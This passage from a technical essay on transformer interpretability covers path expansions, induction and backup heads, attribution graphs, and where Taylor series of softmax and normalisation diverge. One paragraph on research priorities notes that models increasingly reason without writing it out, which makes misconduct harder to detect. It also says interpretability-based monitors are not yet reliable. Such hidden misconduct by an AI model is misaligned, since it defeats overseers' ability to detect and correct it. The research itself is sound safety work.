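In the second run, layer 2 receives 2 and computes an output of 1, but adds the 0.5 it saved when it received only the direct path, so the model's output excludes the path through both layers. A 12-layer model needs at most 13 forced runs to separate all its orders.

Elhage and colleagues recorded the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the next token, after each run. In a two-layer model, adding the paths through two heads reduced the loss only slightly. They concluded that work on this model should focus on the direct path and single heads, especially those in the second layer. They expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, where virtual heads greatly outnumber ordinary ones.

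A small reduction in loss can understate what an order contributes, because the contributions of different orders add up in the logits rather than in the loss. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and that paths of order one and order two each raise the correct token's logit by 2 relative to the other. The first increase reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.13, and the second reduces it from 0.13 to 0.02. The order added second reduces the loss by less than a fifth as much as the first, even though both change the logits equally.

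### Expanding the attention scores

Holding the patterns fixed leaves open why a head attends where it does. The raw score between positions $i$ and $j$ in a second-layer head is

$$x_i'^{\top}\,W^g_{QK}\,x'_j,$$

where $W^g_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each $x'$ is a sum of the embedding and the first-layer heads' outputs, so the score splits into products of one query part and one key part. With 12 first-layer heads, there are 13 parts on each side and 169 kinds of product. If a first-layer head contributes to the query, Elhage and colleagues call this Q-composition, and if it contributes to the key, K-composition. V-composition is the case already in the expansion of the logits, where one head moves information that another has moved before.

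The number of products grows faster than the number of paths to the logits. A head in layer 12 receives $13^{11}$ paths on each side, which form about $3 \times 10^{24}$ pairs. The sum is exact only for the scores. The softmax normalizes each score against all the others, so the attention weights do not split in the same way.

Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, expands queries, keys and values together and compares the result to perturbation theory in physics, with the first layer's output as a small addition to the embedding. Two layers give ten terms, one from the embedding, one from the first layer and eight from the second layer, whose query, key and value can each contain the embedding or the first layer's output. If attention were a plain product, this sum would be exact and its terms would have degrees from one to nine.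 Taylor points out that the softmax makes it only approximate.

Taylor adds that such an expansion is useful only if a few terms account for most of the output. One reason to expect this is that each head reads from and writes to only a small part of the residual stream, typically 64 of 768 dimensions in a small model. But the heads of one layer together usually have about as many dimensions as the stream, so some of them must overlap with heads in the previous layer if their outputs are not small.

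### Induction heads

The most important interaction in the two-layer models is the one behind induction heads, and it does not appear as a path of order two. Given "the quick brown fox … the quick brown", an induction head attends to the token after the earlier "brown" and raises the logit for "fox". A first-layer head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "fox" also records that the previous token was "brown". The second-layer head then uses the second "brown" as its query and matches it to this record in the key at "fox".

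Suppose the text has 50 tokens, the match gives "fox" a score of 8, and all other scores are zero. The induction head puts 98% of its attention on "fox". If the head raises the logit for "fox" by 5 at full attention, its contribution is 4.9. Without the first-layer head there is no match, so attention spreads evenly over the 50 tokens and the contribution falls to 0.1.

In the expansion with fixed attention patterns, the entire 4.9 comes from a path of order one, which runs from the embedding of "fox" through the induction head to the logits. The expansion correctly shows which token the head copies, but omits the first-layer head's role in finding it. Removing all paths of order two while holding the patterns fixed would leave the prediction unchanged. The layers of the two-layer model can therefore depend strongly on each other even though those paths have little effect.

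Derivatives can also underestimate the effect of the first-layer head. At 98% attention, the softmax is nearly flat, so a first-degree estimate predicts that removing the match would lower the attention by 13 percentage points. The actual drop is 96 points.

Elhage and colleagues tested their account of induction heads on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics cannot help predict the next token. The heads still attended to the right tokens. The relevant matrices also had mostly positive eigenvalues, as matching and copying require.

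They later corrected the diagram that had led them to these heads. It showed how strongly each second-layer head used each first-layer head, measured by the size of a product of their matrices. A software error had changed the order of multiplication. Moving the last matrix in such a product to the front leaves the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged, but it can change the product's size, even to zero. The faulty version happened to pick out induction heads particularly well. In the corrected diagram, the first-layer head that attends to the previous token is still important, but two induction heads also use another head that attends to the last several tokens. The error affected only this diagram, not the experiment that removed paths by order.

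### Backup heads

Fixing the attention patterns can also hide interactions involving backup heads. To compare these interactions with the path expansion, we can give each head a switch that is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off. With fixed patterns and no MLPs or normalisation, each path's contribution to the logits is multiplied by the switches of the heads it uses. The interaction between two heads, measured by removing them separately and together, is then exactly the sum of the contributions from paths through both. Two heads in the same layer share no path, so they cannot interact.

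In the full model, removing one head can change where another attends, and MLPs and normalisation can change what that other head contributes. The measurements by Gong and colleagues on GPT-2 small include all these effects. Removing the primary and backup heads together lowered the logit difference by 0.72 more than the two separate removals combined, an interaction larger than the separate effects. This interaction measures how much the two groups compensate for each other. A path expansion can miss that compensation, but it identifies routes, which the measurement does not.

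### Short paths in image networks

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) had earlier applied the idea of paths to image classifiers that also add each module's output to a running vector. Its main example has 54 modules, and a signal can pass through or skip each one, so there are $2^{54}$ paths. More than 95% of them pass through between 19 and 35 modules.

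Deleting almost any single module from the trained network had no noticeable effect, although it removes half of the routes. In a network without skip connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting ten modules from the residual network left about a thousandth of the routes (the paper gives a millionth, but $2^{44}/2^{54}$ is 1/1,024) and raised the error rate from about 6% to 20%. Veit and colleagues conclude that the routes do not depend strongly on one another and behave like an ensemble, a group of networks that vote. However, the modules are nonlinear and each receives the combined output of all earlier ones, so the network's output is not a sum over separate routes. Single deletions could also have small effects because other modules compensate, as backup heads do.

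The gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights, splits exactly into one term per route. By the chain rule, it is a product of factors of the form "one plus the derivative of a module", and multiplying them out gives these terms. The derivatives depend on the input, so this expansion, like the one with fixed attention patterns, applies to one run at a time.

Veit and colleagues sampled routes of each length and found that the gradient shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of modules. They then multiplied the average gradient size by the number of routes for each length, and found that nearly all the gradient came from routes of 5 to 17 modules, which are 0.45% of the total. If each module cut the gradient to about a quarter, it would produce this range, with a peak near 11. The calculation adds magnitudes, so it ignores any cancellation between routes.

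They then trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen modules active at a time, which mostly restricts training to short routes. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training, but the difference was not statistically significant. Long routes were therefore unnecessary for training this classifier. The experiment does not show how much of a transformer's output comes from low path orders.

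### Jet expansions

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, try to separate the paths of networks that include MLPs and normalisation. This is difficult because a nonlinear layer receives a sum, such as the embedding plus an earlier layer's output, and cannot process the two parts separately. They expand the layer around each part as a jet, which is a truncated Taylor series whose expansion point can vary, and average the expansions with weights that add up to one. The remainder is whatever the average fails to reproduce. Applying this procedure to $L$ layers gives $2^L$ paths and a remainder.

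For example, let the layer square its input, and let the two parts be 1 and 2. The true output is $3^2 = 9$. The first-degree expansion around 1 gives $1 + 2\cdot 2 = 5$ at an input of 3, and the one around 2 gives $4 + 4\cdot 1 = 8$. The researcher can choose any weights:

| Weights | Path from the first part | Path from the second part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
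| 0.2 and 0.8 | 1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |

Both rows add up to 9, but the same parts contribute different amounts in each. The expansion therefore depends on the weights as well as the expansion points and the degree. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is not unique, and suggest choosing the weights that minimise the remainder for each input.

A higher degree does not always make the remainder smaller. In this example, second-degree expansions have no remainder because the layer squares its input. If the layer were $\tanh$ and the parts were 0.5 and 2.5, the series around 0.5 would diverge at their sum. Chen and colleagues write that remainders need not vanish as the degree rises, and they present the method as a way to rewrite a network, with no guarantee that the paths approximate it.

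They therefore check the agreement empirically. Over 100 sentences, the logits from several of their expansions of GPT models had an average cosine similarity close to one with the models' own logits. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a constant shared by all the logits can dominate the cosine similarity. For example, the logits (101, 100) and (100, 101) have a cosine similarity of 0.99995 but give the highest probability to different tokens.

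The method can also produce tables of word pairs without running the model on any text, by keeping only paths that skip attention. Chen and colleagues used these tables to compare Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which was further trained on human feedback. A standard toxicity score fell from 21.25 to zero, but the probability these paths gave to toxic word pairs hardly changed, from 0.0345 to 0.0338. With strongly suggestive prompts, the chat version still produced toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training hid the toxic associations without removing them. Because the tables leave out every path through attention, they cannot show how the training changed the model's behaviour.

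Some heads had little effect in their assigned roles. Removing a head associated with mathematical text lowered the relevant logits by 0.157, but removing one associated with the phrase "for … purposes" lowered them by only 0.0019.

### Attribution graphs

MLPs contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so an expansion through attention alone leaves out most of the model. In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team introduced attribution graphs, which include the MLPs but each describe only one prompt. The team first trains a transcoder, which replaces the MLPs and has many more units, called features. Only a few features are active at once, and each ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept.

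The researchers then run the model on a prompt and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed. This makes everything between one feature's output and another's input linear, so the first feature's direct effect on the second is its own activation times a constant. The graph shows active features as nodes and these effects as edges. Extra nodes represent what the transcoder did not reproduce, like a remainder. Because even one prompt activates too many features to examine, the researchers prune the graph to those that contribute most to the output.

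These graphs inherited the blind spot for induction heads, since they took the attention patterns as given. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an explanation of the patterns. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of feature directions $d_a$ with activations $f_a$, the attention score becomes

$$\sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\,f_b(j)\;d_a^{\top}W_{QK}\,d_b,$$

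apart from scaling and what the features leave out. Each term pairs a feature at the position that attends with one at the position that receives attention. In an induction head that copies tokens, the largest terms should pair "the current token is X" with "the previous token was X". This recovers the match that the fixed-pattern expansion misses.

The sum is a second-degree kernel in the features at two positions. With fifty active features at each position, it would have 2,500 terms, one for each pair. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for a simpler description by splitting the space of queries and keys into a few low-rank parts, each with a meaning people can recognise. A head attends strongly when the query and key align within these parts.

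### One layer written out in full

A description of the whole model that holds for every prompt would have to use the weights between features instead of their effects on one text. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calculates all of these virtual weights for a transformer with one layer, four heads and no normalisation. It replaces the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and passes the transcoder's errors through separately. The original model's 2.9 million parameters become 331 million virtual weights.

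| Virtual weights | Number |
|---|---|
| Tokens and positions to logits | 21 million |
| Tokens and positions to features | 21 million |
| Features to logits | 17 million |
| Tokens and positions to logits, through the four heads | 84 million |
| Tokens and positions to features, through the four heads | 84 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions in the attention scores | 105 million |

A large weight can be useless. For example, the strongest weight on the direct path from the token "IN" promotes "utions", even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues call this an interference weight. It exists because thousands of tokens and features share a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so the model cannot set every virtual weight independently.

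They measured each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it, which is negative for a harmful weight. Its effectiveness estimates how much it changes the output probabilities in either direction. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to a token with probability $p$, the effectiveness is

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big].$$

A large weight therefore scores low if its target is never a plausible next token when its source is active. The weight from "IN" to "utions" scored about a thousand times lower than the most effective weights from the same token. The measure depends on a reference distribution, here about 537 million tokens of training text.

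Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Predictions became much worse when only 1% of the weights remained, roughly as many as the original model has parameters. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4% of the weights, still about eight million, would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, though removing many together could have further effects. They suspect that a different set of basic units would give a sparser description, but that a better ranking of the present weights would not.

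Even a large, active term can be misleading on its own. One feature responded to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights came from positions in the text. Position affected the feature directly and through attention, but the two contributions almost cancelled. A researcher who examined either path alone would have concluded that position largely determined when the feature was active.

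Anthropic's team originally chose graphs for single prompts to avoid interference weights. The study showed that a trained transformer contains these weights, but identifying them did not make even a one-layer model simple enough to read as a whole.

### A change of priorities

By then, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a shift towards solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by decomposing them into parts, and that it now prioritizes research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

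One reason was that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved hard to obtain. Lindsey also emphasises that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes misconduct harder to detect from text alone, and that after recent incidents, investigators need to find out why a model acted as it did. The team has made more progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

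## Where expansions of softmax and normalisation fail

Path expansions usually hold the attention patterns and the normalisation factors fixed. Both are computed by dividing by a quantity that depends on the input. A Taylor series for a quotient can diverge even when the series for its numerator and denominator converge everywhere. For softmax and normalisation, a short calculation gives the input size beyond which the series diverges, and trained transformers can exceed both limits.

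### Attention over two tokens

Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, with scores $s_1$ and $s_2$. The first token's weight depends only on the difference $x = s_1 - s_2$:

$$a = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} = \frac12 + \frac{x}{4} - \frac{x^3}{48} + \frac{x^5}{480} - \frac{17x^7}{80640} + \dots$$

When a head attends to two tokens, the softmax weight on one of them is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-x})$ of the difference $x$ between their scores. The zeros of the denominator closest to the origin are at $x = \pm i\pi$, so the Taylor series around $x = 0$ converges only for $|x| < \pi$. At a difference of $\pi$, the larger weight is about 96%, so the series diverges when a head puts more attention than that on one of the two tokens.

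The exponential's series converges everywhere, so the division must cause the failure. The table shows this for a score difference of 4, where the true weight is 0.98. The second column gives the results of expanding the whole weight. The other two give the results of expanding only the exponentials and then dividing, for two pairs of scores that differ by 4.

| Highest degree | Whole weight | Exponentials only, scores 4 and 0 | Exponentials only, scores 0 and −4 |
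|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.83 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.96 | −0.21 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.98 | −0.39 |
| 7 | −1.2 | 0.98 | −10.5 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 14 | 10.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The last two columns both converge because they keep the division, but they converge at very different speeds. Adding the same number to all scores leaves softmax unchanged, but truncating the exponential destroys this property.

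With more tokens, the series for the whole weight converges whenever the highest and lowest scores differ by less than $\pi$. This is because the scores can then be shifted to lie within $\pi/2$ of zero. At complex scores of that size, every exponential has a positive real part, so their sum cannot be zero. Some patterns of scores allow a larger difference. If one token has score $x$ and 49 others have score zero, the series converges for $x$ up to about 5.0, which is still below the score of 8 that the induction head in the previous section needed.

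Typical heads probably exceed the general limit too. In *HOLA*, Ackermann, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated scores with a standard deviation of 3, which they consider about as peaked as those in a real head. If such scores are Gaussian, 46% of pairs of scores differ by more than $\pi$, and the highest and lowest of 50 scores differ by 13.5 on average.

### Taylor attention

Some researchers replace the exponential with its truncated series on purpose, to make attention cheaper. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the cost grows with the square of the text's length. With a first-degree term in place of the exponential, the sum can be rearranged:

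$$\sum_i (q\cdot k_i)\,v_i = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\mathsf T}\Big)\,q.$$

The bracket is a table of fixed size that the model updates once per token, without revisiting earlier tokens. Higher powers of $q\cdot k_i$ work the same way, but the table needs an entry for every distinct product of key components. The number of these products follows the same formula as the number of Volterra coefficients.

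In *Expanding Attention*, Huang (2026) measured running time and accuracy for one head with 16-dimensional queries and keys and 2,048 tokens. Ordinary softmax attention took 33 milliseconds.

| Highest degree | Numbers stored | Relative error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,105 | 0.8% | 3 ms |
| 2 | 9,945 | 0.06% | 10 ms |
| 3 | 62,985 | 0.004% | 139 ms |
| 4 | 314,925 | 0.0003% | 636 ms |
| 5 | 1,322,685 | 0.00002% | 2,270 ms |

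The errors are tiny because the test covered only small attention scores. Huang used random vectors, scaled queries and keys to length one, and halved their dot products, so every score lay between −0.5 and 0.5. The largest attention weight could therefore be at most about 2.7 times the smallest. An induction head that scores its target 8 higher than every other token gives that target about 3,000 times the weight of any other.

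In another test without this scaling, scores reached 5.57, and the error rose from 10.9% at degree four to 14.3% at degree five. The error arises because low-degree polynomials are far from the exponential at strongly negative scores. Huang attributes it to a convergence radius, but the exponential's series converges at every score, and since the method keeps the division, enough terms would remove the error. Huang recommends stopping at an even degree, which keeps all weights positive, but they can still be badly wrong. The second-degree polynomial is 1 at a score of 0 and 5 at a score of −4, so the head would attend most to the token it should ignore.

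Ackermann and colleagues found that the truncated series modelled softmax poorly at their more realistic spread of scores. They also trained heads that multiply two learned inner products. With 16 features per factor there are 256 products, but only 136 are distinct if both factors use the same query features, just as symmetry reduces the number of distinct entries in a second-order kernel. Giving each factor its own features reduced the mismatch with softmax, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, from 1.16 to 0.80 (zero is a perfect match).

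A model trained with a truncated exponential from the start can learn to avoid the scores at which the polynomial is a poor approximation. Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, trained language models of about 300 million parameters this way. As they added terms, the loss moved smoothly towards that of softmax, and by degree ten the difference was negligible. This is good evidence that a polynomial can replace the exponential in a new model, but it does not show that the same polynomial would reproduce the attention patterns of an existing one.

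Mongaras and Larson also replaced the softmax denominator. Dividing each head's output by its norm gave almost exactly the same loss as softmax on three data sets. Dividing by the number of tokens gave a similar loss but made training unstable. The exact denominator is therefore unnecessary, but the version that trained well still divides by a quantity that depends on the input.

Memory is the main obstacle to high-degree expansions. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) notes that the stored table grows roughly as the head's dimension raised to the power of the degree. Huang calculates that a degree-five expansion would need 1.4 gigabytes per head for 64-dimensional heads.

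A related limit applies to all faster algorithms for attention. *Poly-Attention* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) describes earlier results for texts of $n$ tokens. If all query and key entries stay well below $\sqrt{\log n}$, an algorithm can approximate attention accurately in nearly linear time. If they are larger, quadratic time is unavoidable under standard assumptions of complexity theory. In the paper's setup, entries that small keep the scores well below $\log n$, so the largest share of attention any token can receive shrinks to zero as the text grows. The fast approximation therefore covers only heads that spread their attention widely.

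### Attribution patching

The best-known practical use of a Taylor series on transformers stops at first order. Activation patching, which transplants one component's output between runs on two prompts, needs a separate run for every component, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in the language model Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For each component, it multiplies the change in output by the derivative of the result:

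$$\text{effect} \approx (n_{\text{other}} - n_{\text{original}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial n},$$

where $n$ is the component's output and $L$ measures the behaviour of interest on the original prompt.

As with the induction head, this estimate fails when softmax is saturated, with nearly all the attention on one token. If the score difference between two tokens is 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the other, the attention weight falls from 0.98 to 0.5, but the first-order estimate of the new weight is 0.91. The second-, third- and fourth-order estimates are 0.78, 0.61 and 0.46. The series around 4 converges at this distance because its radius is 5.1, so the error comes from truncation. Starting from the unsaturated prompt, the first-order estimate of the change is too large, giving a rise of 1 when the true rise is 0.48.

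Kramár and colleagues worry more about underestimates. A researcher can expose overestimates by properly patching the components with the largest estimates, but never checks the components with small ones. They therefore recompute the softmax exactly for each changed query or key and use derivatives only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. They tested the method on Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, with one prompt that gave the city Barcelona and the country Spain, and another about Beijing and China. Many of the important components that plain attribution patching had missed were queries and keys that strongly changed the attention pattern, and recomputing the softmax recovered most of them.

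A second kind of underestimate arises when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the true effect is 0.1, but a 10% error in the indirect part could reduce the estimate to 0.01. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the calculation with the derivatives through one layer at a time set to zero, then average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

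Both versions found important components with much less computation than the alternatives Kramár and colleagues tested, and worked only somewhat less well on a pair of unrelated texts. Neither is guaranteed to find every important component, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on the largest effect missed. This check assumes that effects roughly add up, which is false for the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

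### Adding a vector before normalisation

Let $r$ be the residual stream at one position and $v$ the vector that a layer adds to it. (If the model subtracts the mean before dividing, both vectors are meant after that step.) Apart from fixed scaling and a small constant that prevents division by zero, the next layer receives $(r+v)/|r+v|$. To find where the series in $v$ converges, multiply $v$ by a number $t$ and look for values of $t$ at which the squared length is zero:

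$$|r+tv|^2 = |r|^2 + 2t\,(r\cdot v) + t^2|v|^2 = 0.$$

The two solutions are complex conjugates whose product is $|r|^2/|v|^2$, so each has absolute value $|r|/|v|$. The full vector corresponds to $t = 1$. The series therefore converges only if $v$ is shorter than $r$, whatever the angle between them. (Exactly parallel vectors are an exception, because adding one to the other leaves the direction unchanged or reverses it.)

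For example, let $r$ have length 1 and let $v$ be perpendicular to it. The part of the normalised sum that points along $r$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+|v|^2}} = 1 - \frac{|v|^2}{2} + \frac{3|v|^4}{8} - \frac{5|v|^6}{16} + \dots$$

At $|v| = 0.5$ these four terms give 0.894, which is correct to three decimals. At $|v| = 2$ the partial sums are 1, −1, 5 and −15, and the true value is 0.45. An expansion around a zero vector is impossible because a zero vector has no direction.

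A layer that doubles the stream's length must add a vector $v$ at least as long as $r$, which puts it outside the limit. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured such a jump in GPT-2 Medium. At the first token of each text, attention in layer 3 increased the stream's length from about 500 to 3,600, so the added vector was at least 3,100 long, about six times the stream's previous length. Later tokens had much shorter vectors, so this example does not show that the series fails at ordinary positions. However, a path expansion that starts from the embedding has to treat everything the layers add as one vector $v$, and this sum can exceed the limit even if each layer's addition is short.

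Researchers usually avoid the series by freezing the normalisation factor, so that a head's logit contribution is its output divided by the factor from the intact run. Baroni and colleagues compared this estimate with the effect of subtracting each head's output before the final normalisation in GPT-2 Small. The average error was 49% of the average effect. Most heads write vectors much shorter than the whole stream, so divergence of the series is an unlikely cause of the error. A small change in the factor matters because it rescales the entire stream. If removing a head changes the factor by 1% and a token's logit is 15, the logit changes by 0.15 through the factor alone. The comparison used the logits of single tokens. The rescaling error should be smaller for differences between two logits, which are often much smaller than the logits themselves.

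### Models without normalisation

Another solution is to remove normalisation from the model. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this for GPT-2 Small with 500 million tokens of further training, which raised the loss by about 0.05. Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the input-dependent factor with a fixed average, one normalisation layer at a time, and trained the model further after each replacement. An extra penalty kept the stream's length similar at different positions. The table compares the loss of these models on web text with that of models that had the same amount of further training but kept normalisation.

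| Model | With normalisation | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Longer training did not close the gap. The average loss can also hide rare failures. On a broader collection of texts, the XL model's average loss was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, but the median losses were close, at 1.09 and 1.01. A very small number of sequences caused nearly all of the difference in the averages, which disappeared when Baroni and colleagues excluded sequences with tokens that never occur in the web text. A truncated Wiener series can also have rare failures that its average error hides.

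Normalisation also helps GPT-2 lower its confidence. Some neurons in its last MLP hardly change which token is most likely, but they lengthen the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and shrinks all the logits. These neurons lose this effect when the division uses a fixed factor, and the models without normalisation were overconfident.

In models without normalisation, a head's direct contribution to a logit can be calculated exactly, whereas the error with normalisation is 49%. But attribution patching had about the same errors with and without normalisation on 480 prompts that require the model to supply the right name, contrary to what researchers had expected. The remaining nonlinearities, softmax and the MLPs, are enough to cause these errors. The test was hard because it replaced the whole residual stream at a position, which is a much larger change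 than replacing one head's output.

### An average cannot equal a product

A finite polynomial can approximate softmax attention over a limited range even where the infinite series diverges, but it cannot equal attention exactly unless it is affine, meaning a constant plus a linear part. Roheda and colleagues, who replaced attention with quadratic layers in their image generator, prove that this holds even if the two only have to agree on an open region of inputs, however small.

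The argument is short for one head and two tokens. Suppose the head averages $x_1$ and $x_2$ and its output equals a polynomial $P$. Multiplying by the softmax denominator gives

$$e^{s_1}(x_1 - P) + e^{s_2}(x_2 - P) = 0.$$

If the score difference varied with the input, $e^{s_1-s_2}$ would have to equal a ratio of two polynomials, which is impossible because an exponential outgrows every such ratio. The brackets cannot both be zero either, since $x_1$ and $x_2$ are different variables. The score difference must therefore be constant, so the output is a weighted sum with fixed attention weights.

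Roheda and colleagues also use a simpler argument to cover other kinds of attention. A weighted average is never longer than the longest vector in it, so the output grows at most in proportion to the input, while a polynomial of degree two or more eventually grows faster. A layer that averages with nonnegative weights can therefore equal a polynomial for all inputs only if that polynomial is affine. This includes Taylor attention whose highest degree is even, as long as it keeps the division. Without the division, first-degree attention is an exact cubic polynomial in the residual stream, but its output can grow with the number of tokens.

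None of this prevents attention from computing products approximately. Let the query contain a number $x$, and let the head choose between two tokens with values $v$ and $-v$ and scores $\delta x$ and 0. Its output is

$$\frac{e^{\delta x} - 1}{e^{\delta x} + 1}\,v = \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\delta x}{2}\Big)\,v \approx \frac{\delta}{2}\,x v.$$

The output matrix can multiply this by $2/\delta$ to give approximately $xv$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.33% for all $x$ between −2 and 2. A smaller $\delta$ reduces the error further, but it never becomes exactly zero over a whole range of inputs.

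The MLP after an attention layer can also create products between tokens, but it cannot choose their coefficients freely. If a single head averages two tokens with weights $A_1$ and $A_2$, a squared term in the activation function gives

$$(A_1x_1 + A_2x_2)^2 = A_1^2x_1^2 + 2A_1A_2\,x_1x_2 + A_2^2x_2^2.$$

The same two attention weights determine all three coefficients, even if the MLP has more neurons, but additional heads or layers add freedom. It is not known whether a stack of several attention layers can exactly equal a polynomial of higher degree. Roheda and colleagues' conjecture that attention needs more parameters than their quadratic layers for the same accuracy also remains open. The theorem assumes inputs that vary continuously, whereas on actual tokens every function is a polynomial in the token indicators.

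### Does attention have fading memory?

Boyd and Chua's theorem guarantees a finite Volterra approximation for time-invariant systems with fading memory. Copying from far back in a text conflicts with fading memory. Ackermann and colleagues train models on such a task. They hide up to eight random codes among passages from books, in texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and ask for one of the codes at the end. If a model solves the task, changing that code in the text changes the answer completely, no matter how far back the code is. Under fading memory, the effect would shrink towards zero as the distance grew.

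Attention dilutes old information according to the number of competing tokens, not the information's age, unless the scores depend on distance. With a score of 8, the induction head's target received 98% of the attention among 50 tokens, but it would receive only 8.5% among 32,000 if the others still scored zero. A score of 12.6 would raise its share to 90%. If a head lowered its scores by a fixed amount for each token of distance, its weights would fall exponentially and it would have fading memory, but it could not do the copying task.

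Trained heads often attend to the oldest token. In the original GPT-2 model that Baroni and colleagues examined, 55% of heads gave the first token at least 30% of their attention. This is weaker evidence against fading memory than copying is, because the first position may contribute nearly the same vector whatever token it holds.

The running sums in Huang's Taylor attention also keep each token's contribution at full size. Other models with such sums multiply them by a decay factor at every step. With a factor of 0.99, a contribution shrinks to about 0.004% of its original size after 1,000 tokens.

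A model with a fixed context window has fading memory in Boyd and Chua's sense, because tokens older than the window have no effect. This is of little practical help. With a window of 32,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, a second-order expansion would have about $10^{18}$ coefficients for pairs of tokens, and even the oldest positions in the window can matter when the model copies a code. Their theorem also requires time invariance, which fails if the model treats the first position in the window differently from the rest, as GPT-2 does.

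During generation, the model's outputs become part of its later inputs, so information can outlast the window. For example, a model with a one-token window that always repeats that token will write its starting token forever. A language model can likewise restate a fact from time to time, keeping it available long after the original mention has left the window. Random sampling can also produce lasting effects, since a slight change in the probabilities can lead to a different token, and every later token then depends on it.

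Feedback caused similar problems for Volterra models of systems with several resting states, where a brief pulse could change the output permanently. A model that repeats its last token is exactly linear in the token indicators at each step, and it has permanent memory only when its output is fed back as input.
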